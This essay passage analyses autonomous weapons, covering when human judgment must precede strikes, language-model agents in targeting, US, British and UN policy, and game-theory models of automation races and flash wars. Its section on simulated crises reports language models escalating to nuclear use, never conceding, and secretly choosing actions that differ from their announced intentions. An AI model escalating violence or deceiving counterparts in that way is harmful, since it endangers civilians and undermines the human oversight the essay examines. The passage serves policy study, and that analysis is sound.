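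Article 51 offers some further support because it forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. A commander who approves strikes on any launcher within an area for six hours isn't quite doing that, because the drone still has to find each launcher. But a critic could fairly say that each strike is a separate attack, and that a single assessment for all six hours omits the comparison the law requires for each.

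The two positions are closer than they sound. Since 2021 the Red Cross has wanted to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It proposes allowing others only against objects that are military by nature and only in places without civilians, with limits on the duration, area and number of strikes, and with a person able to intervene. Within those limits, it accepts that a machine may apply a judgment somebody made earlier. Schmitt and Thurnher also want limits on the mission, but they would let the commander set most of them.

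### A ship and a drone

A destroyer might switch its missile system to automatic for a 20-minute passage, to intercept supersonic objects flying just above the sea. Distinction is easy because no civilian aircraft flies that fast and low. Proportionality is also easy because the interception takes place over open water and may save hundreds of sailors. The crew can take most precautions before the passage, by checking the air routes and testing the ship's identification equipment. For fighting at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which is slightly less demanding than all feasible precautions, according to the Red Cross's commentary. Both sides should accept judgment exercised beforehand in this case. They should stop accepting it if the captain widens the rule to include slow aircraft near an airliner route, because the judgment would then be valid only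 while the crew knew what was in the air.

The rules on distinction and proportionality protect civilians, but a captain also has to weigh the risk of hitting friendly forces. USS Jarrett's gun hit an American battleship, and the Patriot crews and USS Gettysburg shot down friendly jets. None of these incidents broke either rule, so a setting can be lawful and still be a bad one.

Suppose a drone hunts military trucks for six hours along a road near a town. The commander watches the road at 05:00 and sees one civilian car an hour. If each car spends 10 seconds within the blast radius of a target, a strike at a random moment has about a 0.3% chance of hitting one. By 08:00 a car passes every minute and the chance is about 15%. The risk is then more than 50 times what the commander judged it to be at 05:00, although the drone and the trucks are exactly as the commander expected.

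Anyone could have foreseen the morning traffic. Under Schmitt and Thurnher's approach, a careful commander could end the mission at 06:00 and forbid a strike if the drone detects another vehicle nearby. A funeral procession at 05:30 is harder to foresee, and passengers in a parked car may be hard to detect. The Red Cross would object even to the shorter mission because civilians use the road. Its position rules out some strikes that would have been lawful and militarily useful, but it doesn't depend on the commander foreseeing the funeral.

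The case for relying on judgment exercised beforehand is much stronger if someone has identified one truck and the drone has ten minutes to reach it, because that person knows what they are judging and roughly what surrounds it. For a roaming weapon near civilians, the case is persuasive only if the mission is so short and specific that the weapon does very little roaming.

### When the machine interprets the order

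Schmitt and Thurnher had in mind machines that apply fixed settings, but an AI agent built on a language model can take a goal in ordinary language, break it into steps, use tools such as sensors and databases, and check the results before deciding what to do next. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (April 2026), the ethicist Davidovic argues that armed forces can't justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations under current or foreseeable conditions. She is mainly concerned with agents that combine intelligence from many sources or manage a battle.

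Her argument rests on four abilities that make such agents useful. An agent takes the initiative, for example by sending another sensor to look at a doubtful object without asking anyone. It interprets material such as radio transcripts and half-redacted reports. When told to maintain air superiority over a sector, it sets its own sub-goals and reorders them when a new track appears. It remembers earlier missions, so it may accept weaker evidence today because a similar vehicle turned out to be hostile last week. In each case the agent makes a choice that a person used to make. Even if it is coded to ask a human when in doubt, the agent still has to interpret what counts as doubt.

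People exercise judgment when they design and test an agent, but Davidovic argues that this judgment can be too far removed from the outcome. She accepts that a human need not decide every step. Her test is whether a person's judgment is a key part of any explanation or justification of what happened. A Phalanx gun passes because engineers chose the range at which it opens fire and a crew switched it to automatic. An agent may fail because neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's explain why it pointed to one truck and ignored another.

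Small chances of departing from a commander's judgment add up over many choices. If an agent makes ten interpretive choices on the way to a target, and each has an independent 98% chance of matching what the commander would have chosen, all ten match about 82% of the time. With 50 choices, the figure is about 36%. This calculation is rough, since the choices are unlikely to be independent and many of the mismatches wouldn't matter. Still, testing each choice separately could make the agent look much more faithful to the commander's judgment than it is.

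Her test may be too strict. A commander's intent doesn't fully explain a lieutenant's actions either, yet armies rely on lieutenants, whom a court can question and punish for a bad decision. The problem with an automated decision is therefore less its distance from the commander's intent than the lack of anyone at the point of decision who can answer for it. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, make a similar point about an accountability gap, and add that complex systems can behave in ways that nobody programmed.

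Developers could test how much an agent's choice of target depends on its order and how much on its memory of past missions. They might give the agent the same order and sensor data 100 times, each time with a different memory. The order explains the choice fairly well if the agent picks the same target 99 times, but much less if it picks that target 60 times. In the second case, the people who approved the agent can't claim to have judged the strike. An agent that passed this test in a narrow task might reasonably count as carrying out an earlier human judgment.

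Live supervision is the other proposed remedy. Davidovic doubts that a person could follow so many decisions in real time, and thinks the supervisor would need another agent, which would also have to interpret what it sees. A person could still approve the final strike, but approval adds little if the agent has already discarded the evidence that a building is a school, because the person relies on the agent they are reviewing.

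The design argument also requires unusually careful design and testing, because the design has to stand in for judgment at the time of the strike. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October 2026 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Most teams had taken at least first steps, some projects were at an early stage, and ten projects may not be typical. Still, these answers don't suggest that the Pentagon's design work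 is careful enough.

Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She also notes that there is no public evidence that her main example, Anduril's battle-management platform Lattice, relies on a language-model agent. But the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for developing agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the argument will probably soon apply to real systems.

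### The moral case for automation

Supporters of automation compare machines with people as they are. Zampaglione and colleagues describe drone pilots whose fatigue, distress and mental overload slow their reactions and cause mistakes. Software has none of these problems. The roboticist Ronald Arkin went further in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because robots don't act out of anger and needn't protect themselves.

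Self-protection can greatly reduce how certain a force needs to be before it shoots. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint with five soldiers. If it carries a bomb and nobody stops it, all five die. If it is harmless and they shoot, the driver dies. Counting each life equally, and leaving out the bomber's, shooting saves lives on average once the chance of a bomb exceeds one in six. If a robot valued at a hundredth of a life replaces the soldiers, the chance has to exceed 99%. A government that sends the robot can therefore wait for much better evidence before it kills anyone.

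This benefit depends on the government raising the threshold, and it comes from removing the soldiers, so a remotely operated robot would provide it too. Autonomy has a further advantage when the enemy jams the link or hunts the operators, as Russia does in Ukraine. That is a serious moral consideration, and people who want a human to approve every strike should weigh the danger to those operators.

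The claim about errors needs evidence for each task. Tired people make mistakes that a machine would not, but every copy of a machine can make the same mistake. If officers misidentify 5% of targets and software misidentifies 3%, using the software causes fewer deaths on average. But its errors may all fall on one kind of vehicle, which would put the people who drive such vehicles in greater danger than before.

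Better accuracy also addresses only some of the reasons people give for wanting human judgment. Davidovic lists safety, responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability. Lower error rates help with safety, and a named commander who sets narrow limits can bear responsibility. But accuracy does not answer the objection that a person has a right not to be killed by a machine's decision. That objection applies much more strongly to a drone looking for people than to a ship shooting at missiles. Because no test result bears on it, it is the hardest part of the dispute to settle.

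### American and British policy

The current US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't specify when that judgment must take place. Its closest thing to a rule on timing is the requirement that a weapon complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive thus accepts judgment made beforehand, within limits of time and area, and lets the people who use the weapon decide how long the period may be.

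The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required the directive to be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. The new version is meant to secure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment". It requires AI to be controllable and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A force could meet that definition by correcting a drone after its first bad strike, so a revised directive based on it would be weaker than the 2023 text unless it also kept the older wording.

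Outsiders would struggle to tell how either version works in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through the directive's review.

A separate targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish, goes further on who starts an attack. Bloomberg saw the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It cites speed as a reason that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. The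 Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That describes practice, but the directive has never required it, and the statement doesn't define a critical decision.

A Senate defence bill would make it illegal for the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This would cover planning software, which matters after Minab, but the bill doesn't define the phrase either.

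Britain's policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. In June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* reported that defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose the targets. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That may be a reason to change the policy, but Britain's legal duties under Article 57 don't depend on whether its enemy keeps them. If British forces let a drone choose its own targets, a commander would still have to show that everything feasible had been done to verify them.

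### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts has a draft text saying that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is needed to ensure compliance with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. According to Davidovic, agreement is growing that this judgment can be exercised before deployment. Governments that rely on cautious thresholds set in advance could agree to the draft wording, as could governments that want a person to look at each target.

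The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, pointing out that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations the month before.

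In Geneva, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule on how close to the attack a human must exercise judgment.

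## What happens when both sides automate for speed

Officials in rival countries can make the same argument as the British official who said that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". If each government drops human approval because it expects the other to, both may end up less safe than if both had kept it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this happens.

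### The race as a game

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to keep human approval for a class of weapons. If both keep it, both score 0. If only one drops it, that side gains 6 points from being faster and the other loses 6. Automation also makes accidental fighting more likely, and for that risk each side loses 2 points if one has automated and 5 if both have.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
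|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A 0, B 0 | A −8, B 4 |
| **A drops approval** | A 4, B −8 | A −5, B −5 |

A scores higher by dropping approval, whether B keeps it (4 against 0) or drops it (−5 against −8). The same is true for B, so both drop approval and score −5, although each would score 0 if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends heavily on the numbers:

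| Assumptions | Only side to drop approval | Only side to keep it | Each side, if both drop it | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | −8 | −5 | Both drop it |
| Accidents cost 7 if one side automates, 10 if both do | −1 | −13 | −10 | Both keep it, or both drop it |
| Accidents cost 2 if one side automates, 20 if both do | 4 | −8 | −20 | One side drops it |
| Being faster is worth only 1 point | −1 | −3 | −5 | Both keep it |

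If accidents are very harmful even when only one side automates, each government will keep requiring human approval as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Talks are most useful in this case, because fear alone could push both into automating. If accidents are disastrous only when both sides automate, each wants to automate first so that the other holds back. If being faster gives little advantage, both keep human approval without any agreement. A government can partly reduce the advantage of speed on its own, by detecting attacks earlier or having forces that can survive a first attack.

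Long-term rivals may also hold back for fear of retaliation. Suppose the original payoffs recur every year and each government values next year's points at 90% of this year's. A government that secretly drops approval gains 4 points a year until its rival finds out, after which both score −5. Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least eight years. For a government that values next year at 60%, perhaps because it expects a war soon, two years of hiding it are enough. Hiding it would be fairly easy, because approval is often a setting, which satellites can't photograph. Both sides could also keep approval throughout peacetime and drop it within seconds of the first shot.

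Jamming, like speed, can be a reason to drop human approval. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan because jamming may make communication impossible. A government persuaded by this argument would automate even if China promised not to.

### Automatic fire as a threat

A government can also drop approval deliberately, as a threat. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government can strengthen its position by giving up its ability to back down. In a standard illustration, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because only the other driver can now prevent a crash.

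Horowitz has applied this to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American ships blockaded the island. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells his imaginary version, in which the ships fire automatically at any Soviet vessel that crosses the blockade line. If Soviet leaders know this, they are the ones who choose between peace and war.

Suppose the leaders facing a blockade gain 3 points if they run it unopposed and lose 10 if the ships fire. They should stay back if they think the chance of the ships firing is above about 23%. An automatic threat can therefore work even on leaders who suspect a bluff, as long as they believe there is some chance that it is real. Horowitz thinks it would be hard to convince them of this, since a ship looks the same under automatic or human control.

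The threat can also misfire. Suppose the United States loses 2 points if the Soviets run the blockade, which they certainly would without the threat, and 5 points if fighting starts. The automatic system is worth having if the chance that it fires anyway, for example at a captain who never received the warning, is below 40%. If the United States instead loses 500 points when fighting starts, because fighting could lead to nuclear war, that chance has to be below 0.4%.

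In the real crisis, President John F. Kennedy let the Soviet tanker Bucharest through, which gave both governments more time. To do the same, an automatic system would have needed an exception for that ship, written before anyone knew it would matter.

### Nuclear warnings and delegation in advance

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Under a policy of launch on warning, a government fires its own missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Suppose it takes 2 minutes to detect the attack, 5 to assess it and reach the leader, and 5 to send the order and launch. These steps take 12 minutes in total, so the leader has 18 minutes to decide when the enemy's missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and no time when it takes 12.

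Leaders can also deal with short warning by delegating authority in advance. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain American commanders to use nuclear weapons if they were under attack and couldn't reach him. A person would still decide, but it would be an officer who might know much less than the president about the wider situation.

The Soviet Union went further towards automation with a system called Perimeter. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order to attack.

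Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, told *Wired* in 2009 that a senior official had to switch the system on in a crisis and that a crew in a bunker made the final decision. If so, it was less automatic than its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests. He also thought it made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that the Soviet Union could still retaliate if he died. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly deter an American president in the way Schelling described.

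In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He later said that five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. He had no authority to launch, so reporting an attack would not have started a war automatically, but it would have left his superiors only minutes to decide how to respond.

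Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years and a real surprise attack comes once every thousand years. About 99% of its alarms are then false, and a rule to launch on any alarm would almost certainly start a war by mistake. The odds change in a crisis, when an attack is more likely, but leaders can only guess by how much.

AI might give the leader more time by spotting a launch sooner, but Horowitz points out that developers would have to train it on simulated attacks. In a brief for Erskine in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the political scientist Benjamin Zala recommends that governments use AI-assisted warnings only for limited purposes, such as moving forces out of the way of an attack, where a false alarm does much less harm than in a decision to launch.

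Horowitz expects governments to take fewer risks with automation the more confident they are that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait for the warheads to land and still retaliate, while North Korea or Pakistan may be more tempted to automate. His argument fits the version of the game in which being faster is worth little. He acknowledges that there is almost no evidence yet on how AI affects nuclear stability, so his prediction is based on theory.

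### Escalation before leaders can intervene

In *Army of None*, Scharre warns that rival automated forces could start a "flash war", similar to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010. Trading programs reacted to one another, and US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in one of the markets helped stop the fall, but Scharre argues that war has no similar mechanism to pause the fighting.

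Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" (2019) adds that leaders may escalate before any machines interact, because expecting to lose a machine-speed war quickly gives them a stronger reason to strike first. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also reports concern that flash wars and fast autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation.

A simple model shows what the flash-war argument depends on. Suppose two automated forces keep retaliating, each reply is 10% larger than the attack it answers, and leaders need ten minutes to understand what is happening and stop it:

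| Time between one attack and the reply | Replies in ten minutes | Size of the last reply, compared with the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 | About 300 times |
| 2 minutes | 5 | 1.6 times |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 1.2 times |

Ten-second exchanges are possible in cyber operations, or between drones and ships that are already close together, although ships would run out of missiles long before the sixtieth reply. Missiles fired from hundreds of kilometres away take minutes to arrive, so leaders would have some time even if decisions were instant. The claim is much more plausible for forces that are close together than for a war between continents.

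Whether the exchange escalates also depends on how each side measures an attack. Suppose both sides program their forces to reply in equal measure, but each counts the harm it suffers as 20% greater than the attacker does. Each reply will then be 20% larger than the last, and each government will believe it is only matching the other. If each reply were instead 10% smaller than the last, the exchange would fade out.

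Military leaders have good reasons to prevent this. Horowitz notes that they dislike losing control of escalation and test important systems thoroughly. Those tests may still miss the problem, because each side can test only its own software. The law professor Ashley Deeks, another contributor to Erskine's report, lists unintended interactions between two AI-driven systems as a possible cause of error in decisions to use force. She suggests that close allies test their systems against one another. This would show whether two cautious systems can trigger escalation in each other, though an enemy's system might behave differently.

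### Wargames and reactions to machine errors

Nobody has yet observed two heavily automated major powers in a crisis, so most of the direct evidence comes from games. In a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve, much as Schelling's theory would predict. The report concludes that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines are likely to be worse than people at interpreting human signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

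One game shows that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is. War on the Rocks explains that organisers usually run a wargame only a few times, with many variables they can't control, and that players have an unrealistically strong bias towards action. Without a matching game played at human speed, it is also hard to tell how much of the escalation automation caused.

People misread signals even without automation. In a Department of Defense simulation of a conflict between the United States and China, the Chinese side moved some nuclear missiles to keep them safe, and the American side took this as a show of resolve. The Chinese side later deployed missile submarines as a deliberate signal, but the American side missed it because they had no intelligence about the deployment. Removing automation wouldn't prevent such errors, though an automated force might make them faster.

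The reaction to an accident matters as much as the accident itself. Research described in Just Security suggests that national-security experts are less forgiving when an AI-directed system causes an incident, such as shooting down an aircraft, than when a person does. Some may want to punish the rival for letting a machine decide to kill. The article does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect, and what experts say about an imagined incident may differ from how a government responds to a real one.

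If the finding is right, a more accurate machine could still be more dangerous. Suppose it causes half as many mistaken shootdowns as a human crew, but each is three times as likely to lead to retaliation. The total risk of retaliation rises by 50%. Deeks therefore advises states to hesitate to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people, though in this example even a system twice as accurate would increase the risk.

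### Simulated crises played by language models

Researchers can run more games if language models play the leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues with five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4. Each model made military and foreign-policy decisions for a country, and another model generated the consequences. All five showed statistically significant escalation early on. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or even nuclear actions.

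*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell these accidents from deliberate choices.

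Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. After one side took a nuclear action, which could be only a threat, the other de-escalated just 25% of the time. No model chose one of the eight options for conceding something, even when it was losing. The most they did to calm a crisis was to use less force.

Automatic threats of the kind Schelling described rely on the other side backing down, so they would work poorly against opponents like these. Trusting an opponent's word did not make the games safe either. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

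Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal for GPT-5.2. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak escalation level was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If the deadline made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

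But these deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time the models had for each decision. A player who knows that the game ends on turn 20 can attack on the last turn without fear of a reply, and a player who is losing has little reason to hold back. Their situation is more like that of a leader facing certain defeat tomorrow than that of a captain with 14 seconds to decide. Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

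GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the program's accident rule escalated an already very aggressive choice. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. The simulation supports the worry that accidents are more dangerous when both sides are already close to all-out war. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, but Payne set how often they happened, so the simulation can't show how common they would be in reality.

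The wording of a model's instructions also affects the results. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) recorded 108,427 actions in a simulated dispute over Greenland and found that framing the situation in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. This suggests that developers could make such a system more restrained. It also means that a simulation's escalation rate partly depends on the prompt's wording, and running the same prompt thousands more times wouldn't change that.

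All these experiments tested models acting as governments, which isn't how armed forces mostly use AI today. They provide little evidence about whether two missile-defence systems would provoke each other, since those systems follow engagement rules and don't reason about national reputation. They are more relevant to software that advises leaders in a crisis.

### The case for longer wars

Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that AI will necessarily make wars faster. They expect an enemy who can't win the automated contest to change it. If software gets better at finding targets, the enemy can feed it false data, adopt unfamiliar tactics, or hide among civilians so that every strike is controversial. The enemy can also undermine the human judgment that the machines depend on by spreading disinformation, dividing allies or challenging the legitimacy of the war.

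Part of the delay they expect would come from within the force that uses AI, because more people would have a say in the values set for the machines and more could block a decision. AI-enabled wars could then drag on without a clear result, even if individual engagements took seconds.

Attacks on data can be simple. In an essay for CSIS, the strategist James Johnson writes that in 2009 Shiite militia fighters used off-the-shelf software to watch unsecured video from American Predator drones. An enemy who can watch a drone's video has a much better chance of staying out of its view.

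The war in Ukraine fits the prediction in several ways. It has lasted more than four years, although both sides have adopted drones and automation quickly. Developers responded to radio jamming with onboard AI and with drones that a person controls through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't disrupt. The other side then had to find a way to counter each solution. But minefields, artillery and the size of both armies also help explain the war's length, and nobody can say how long it would have lasted without automation.

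Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh is evidence against Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction. Azerbaijan won in 44 days, with a lot of help from drones and loitering munitions. Armenia's air defences were mostly old, and it had little time to adapt. The prediction may therefore apply mainly to opponents who survive long enough to change their methods.

The American campaign against Iran supports part of their argument, since its very fast opening was followed by months of dispute over the strike on the school in Minab. But Iran had done nothing to corrupt the data behind that strike.

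A war can last for years even if its battles are fast. Two fleets might destroy much of each other's equipment in an afternoon, and their governments might then fight for years with whatever they could build. The faster side could win the first day and still lose the war, so a government shouldn't accept a large risk of accidental escalation just because it expects a quick victory.

### Joint ways to slow decisions

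Rivals can try to reduce these risks together through confidence-building measures, which make accidental war less likely. Examples include sharing information and giving notice of military exercises. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a link can help leaders prevent another exchange of attacks, though it can't stop one that is over in seconds.

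An accident caused by software would be harder to explain. A government can say that a missile launched itself, but Horowitz notes that this is difficult to demonstrate, and a government that launched it deliberately would make the same claim. He suggests an autonomous incidents agreement, under which countries would share information about the automated systems they deploy. He models it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which he thinks reduced the risk of accidental conflict only slightly. He expects the new agreement to work best in peacetime.

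Existing rules for encounters at sea are written for ships with crews. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that some rules require precautions an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as posting lookouts, while others cover only crewed ships and aircraft. Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, has proposed measures ranging from a US statement on new norms to extensive negotiations with China.

Limits on where forces can go are easier to check than limits on their software. A missile flying at 300 m/s takes 17 seconds to cover 5 km and nearly three minutes to cover 50 km. An agreement to keep armed drones 50 km from the other side's ships would therefore give crews more time to decide, and both governments could verify it by radar. The governments would give up the advantage of being close, which may be why they sent the drones.

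In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Horowitz, Britain and France have also said they won't integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. This limit is useful because it rules out a fully automatic version of Perimeter. Governments that already want to keep such decisions to themselves give up fairly little by accepting it, but Horowitz expects countries that fear losing their leaders in a first strike to be less willing to do so.

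The agreement between Biden and Xi leaves out much of what happens before the final decision. A president who has six minutes to respond to an AI system's warning still controls the launch, even if there is no time to question it. The agreement also leaves out conventional forces, although fighting between them is the most likely way for a nuclear crisis to begin.

Verification is another weakness. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* says there is no way to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, and concludes that nobody could realistically enforce an arms-control agreement if countries deployed such models today. That conclusion is too strong for limits on distance or numbers, which don't depend on how a model reasons. It is more convincing for a promise to keep a person in control, because an inspector who watched an officer approve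 a launch in an exercise still might not know what would happen in a war.

Governments can adopt some precautions without an agreement. A government could let its ships shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require a person to approve any strike on the ships or bases that fired them. Its ships would still be defended at machine speed, while the decision to retaliate could wait a few minutes. Waiting would be hardest for a force with too few interceptors to survive the delay, so buying more interceptors could also give its leaders more time to think.
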